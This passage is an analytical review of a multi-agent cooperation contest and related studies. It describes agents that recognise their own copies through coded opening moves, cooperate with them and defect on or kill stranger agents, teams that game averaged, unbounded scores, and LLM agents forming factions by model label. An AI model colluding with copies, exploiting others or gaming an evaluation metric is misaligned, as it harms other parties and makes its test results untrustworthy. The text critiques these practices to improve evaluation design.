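- The team called rookie planned to turn its agents blue, an unpopular colour in Allelopathic Harvest, but mixed up the codes for red and blue and did poorly in that game.
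- MeltingTeam thought that the ideal agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate with its own population and defect on everyone else. It couldn't tell the two apart from the images, so it trained plain cooperators.

### What the rules paid for

Recognising teammates paid off because the organisers filled all the focal seats in a scenario with agents from one team's submission and counted only those agents' returns. For example, eight players each play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with every other player. Six are focal agents from one team, and two are strangers who always cooperate.

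| What the focal agents do | Points for each focal agent | Points for each stranger | Total for all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 21 | 21 | 168 |
| Defect on everyone | 15 | 3 | 96 |
| Cooperate with copies, defect on strangers | 25 | 3 | 156 |

The discriminating agents rank first by focal return. Each gains 4 points over a plain cooperator, and each stranger loses 18.

Trivedi and colleagues found similar behaviour when they watched videos of the top 12 entries. In one Territory episode, two focal agents worked together to kill the only background agent and then shared the territory. In a Clean Up scenario where the background players clean only if somebody else does, the focal agents lined up to recognise one another, started cleaning, and left to eat apples once the background players had joined in. The organisers don't consider the second case necessarily antisocial,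 since the river did get cleaned. Across the top 12, teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low ones, especially teams with hand-written rules.

The choice of scenarios also made cooperation less necessary than the announcement suggested. Trivedi and colleagues chose scenarios in which an agent can reach its goals while promoting everyone's welfare, but that doesn't mean it has to promote everyone's welfare to reach them. Of the four public Territory scenarios, two had aggressive background players and two had background players that did nothing. None had a background player that would reciprocate cooperation. The rookie team concluded that players in this game "should be extremely aggressive", which seems a reasonable conclusion from the scenarios it had.

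Because scores were averaged over the games and had no upper limit, a team could rank high by doing very well in only a few of them. For example, a team that scored 3 in one game and 0.4 in each of the other three would average 1.05 and beat a team that scored 1 in all four. The top two teams excelled in a few games and did badly in others.

Finally, the hidden scenarios were close to the public ones. AIcrowd told contestants in advance that the practice scenarios came from the same distribution as the final test, and a team could get up to 20 rounds of feedback on them. The number of teams that beat the best baseline was eight in each phase (development, practice and final). This could mean that the agents generalized well, or that the final required little generalization. In the later Concordia contest, by contrast, several entrants' scores fell sharply between development and the final.

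Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players. They hadn't allowed for hand-written agents, which overfit more to focal return. They think that ranking teams game by game would have kept a team from winning by doing well in only a few games, and that the scenarios should have varied more. They also think that scoring entries on several measures of social welfare would have made antisocial strategies less rewarding.

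### What the winner was good at

The organisers also tried to find out which abilities contributed to each score. They tagged every scenario with its demands, such as defence or flexibility, and fitted a statistical model to estimate each entry's ability to meet each demand. These estimates make up the entry's capability profile.

The best team overall had one of the weakest profiles in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which fits its preference for red items. It was strong as a visitor, in defence and in flexibility. An entry from the low-ranked team_11 was weak almost everywhere but had the highest estimated ability in Allelopathic Harvest.

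These profiles are rough because each rests on only 51 scenario averages. Across eight entries, they cut the error in predicting unseen scores by roughly half compared with using the entry's mean score. For one of the eight, they were no better than the mean.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, made a finer analysis of the same data. They kept seven demands, including reciprocity, forgiveness and visiting. In their model, an entry's expected score in a scenario is a product of seven factors, one per demand:

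Λ = Π_j [(1 − δ_j) × ρ + δ_j × θ_j]

Here δ_j is 1 if the scenario makes demand j and 0 otherwise, θ_j is the entry's ability to meet that demand, and ρ is the entry's base chance, the factor that applies when a demand is absent.

The winning team's best entry had a base chance of 0.837 and a reciprocity of 0.416. An entry from team_4, which ranked lower, had 0.811 and 0.820. If a scenario makes none of the seven demands, the winner's expected score is 0.837⁷, or 0.29, and the other entry's is 0.811⁷, or 0.23. If the scenario demands only reciprocity, the winner's expected score halves to 0.14, while the other entry's stays at 0.23. So which entry ranks higher depends on how many scenarios demand reciprocity.

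Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading entries may have gained much of their edge in scenarios where cooperation didn't matter. The evidence supports this only moderately. The researchers kept only demands that were associated with lower scores, and some demands appear in few scenarios. They also left the game out of the model, so the winner's low reciprocity may reflect its weakness in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They recommend tagging more scenarios with each demand, dropping duplicate tags (three of the original 16 marked exactly the same scenarios) and adding the game as a factor.

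### Recognition in other tests

The Southampton programs that colluded to win the 2004 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament also relied on recognizing each other. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) explain in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* that each program opened with a fixed sequence of moves. The team won again in 2005, and in both years some moves went wrong at random.

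Random errors helped the team because teammates can ignore each other's accidental defections, while tit-for-tat players punish each other for them. In simulations where one move in ten went wrong, a team of five among 18 other players produced the winner 96 percent of the time, and a team of two did so 48 percent of the time. A limit of 20 programs per institution didn't stop Southampton in 2005.

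Other researchers had proposed removing the lowest scorers after each round of matches, since helpers who sacrifice themselves for a leader should drop out first. Rogers and colleagues found that with random errors the helpers scored well too, because they gained more from one another than they gave up to the leader. When the format removed the player with the lowest running total, a team of three or more won every time.

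A handshake should help less when few teammates are present. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* reports that strategies with handshakes resisted newcomers well, but that the best invaders of larger populations never defected first. A tester might therefore look for entries that do much better as residents than as visitors, but that sign isn't reliable, because the contest winner was also an excellent visitor, with an estimated ability of 0.97.

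Language models can form in-groups without a secret signal if they are told who they are playing with. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into games where the whole group wins or loses together. In one game, three quarters of the agents had to vote for the same leader. When agents could see each other's model family, they formed factions along those lines, and the success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent. The factions followed the labels even after the experimenters shuffled them, and disappeared when the experimenters removed the labels.

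These games had no conflict of interest, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a social dilemma. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested labels in a two-player, 20-round public-goods game. Each player got 10 points a round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split them equally. The experimenters falsely told some models that they were playing against themselves.

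When the prompt named their co-players, all four models contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round if told to put the common good first, and 2.0 to 3.3 points more if told to maximise their own payoff. Most of these differences shrank to less than a point when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules each round and no longer asked for reasoning. A tester who names the co-players may therefore raise or lower cooperation without learning much about how the agents treat strangers.

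Hiding names is an easy fix for language models, but it wouldn't have stopped the contest winner, whose agents recognised each other by their moves.

### Should focal return remain the main score?

Agapiou and colleagues argue for focal return over total welfare. Their argument is sound for a suite that includes games of pure conflict, but weaker for the contest, because all four of its games had mixed motives. The organisers defined total welfare for the contest as the sum of all players' returns, but they didn't rank teams by it.

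Ranking agents by total welfare has a serious fault of its own, because it can favour an agent that lets itself be exploited. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, always cooperate and always defect earn 50 points together, while tit-for-tat and always defect earn 23. The total also doesn't show how the rewards were divided. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) therefore uses four measures in Clean Up and a harvesting game: the total reward, how equal the rewards are, how much work the group does for the public good, and how evenly the agents share that work.

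Testers can keep focal return as the main score if they also set a minimum for the background players' returns. When the background players cooperate or reciprocate, a tester could require that they earn at least as much as they would if ordinary background players filled the focal seats. The two agents that killed their neighbour would fail this test if that neighbour had been peaceful. The minimum shouldn't apply to free riders and aggressors, because an agent is right to defend itself against them even though this lowers their returns.

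### A checklist for published claims

Anyone who reads that some agents "generalize to new partners" can check the claim against six common faults:

| Fault | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked co-players | Developers saw scores on the hidden scenarios before the final, or the scenarios were already public | Use new kinds of co-player once, and report scenarios that gave feedback separately |
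| In-group recognition | High focal returns go with low background returns, or the focal score collapses when the tester scrambles the agents' opening moves | Fill the focal seats from several teams or training runs, and hide names and labels |
| Averaging across games | The authors give one overall number, or one game's score is far above the rest | Rank the agents in each game and report the worst game |
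| One-sided mix | Some game has no cooperators, no exploiters or no reciprocators among its co-players | Include all three kinds in every game and fix their weights beforehand |
| Few seeds | The error bars cover only repeated episodes, or the authors report their best run | Train several times, report every run and pair agents from different runs |
| Only fixed opponents | Every co-player stopped learning before the test | Train an exploiter against the frozen agent and report both players' returns |

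Randomizing an agent's first few moves costs a real cooperator little, but an agent that uses those moves as a password will lose its teammates' cooperation. The tester should also randomize the first moves of a few ordinary cooperators for comparison, since some strangers never cooperate again after an early defection.

Narrow error bars are easy to misread. In the contest, the 95 percent intervals of the top 12 teams barely overlapped, and the order held when the organisers dropped the best and worst quarters of the episodes, although the gaps shrank. Both checks account only for luck from one episode to the next, so they support the ranking of the submitted agents but not a ranking of the methods behind them.

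A high score against fixed opponents can also hide a different weakness. Leibo and colleagues warn that a policy that works against one set of co-players may be useless if those players change. The contest winner, for example, would mistake a background player for a teammate if that player learned to turn and fire its beam on cue, and the impostor could then attack. The Southampton programs guarded against this by checking that a supposed teammate kept cooperating, and they defected if it stopped. Testing against bots that never learn can't show whether an agent has such a guard.

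Published results rarely avoid all six faults, but the checklist helps identify which conclusions they support. For example, Advantage Alignment's score of 1.63 in Commons Harvest comes from the best of ten training runs, in one game, with over-harvesters as the only strangers. The score is good evidence that the method can produce agents that withstand over-harvesters, but it is weak evidence about a typical training run and doesn't show how the agents would treat a stranger who harvests with restraint.
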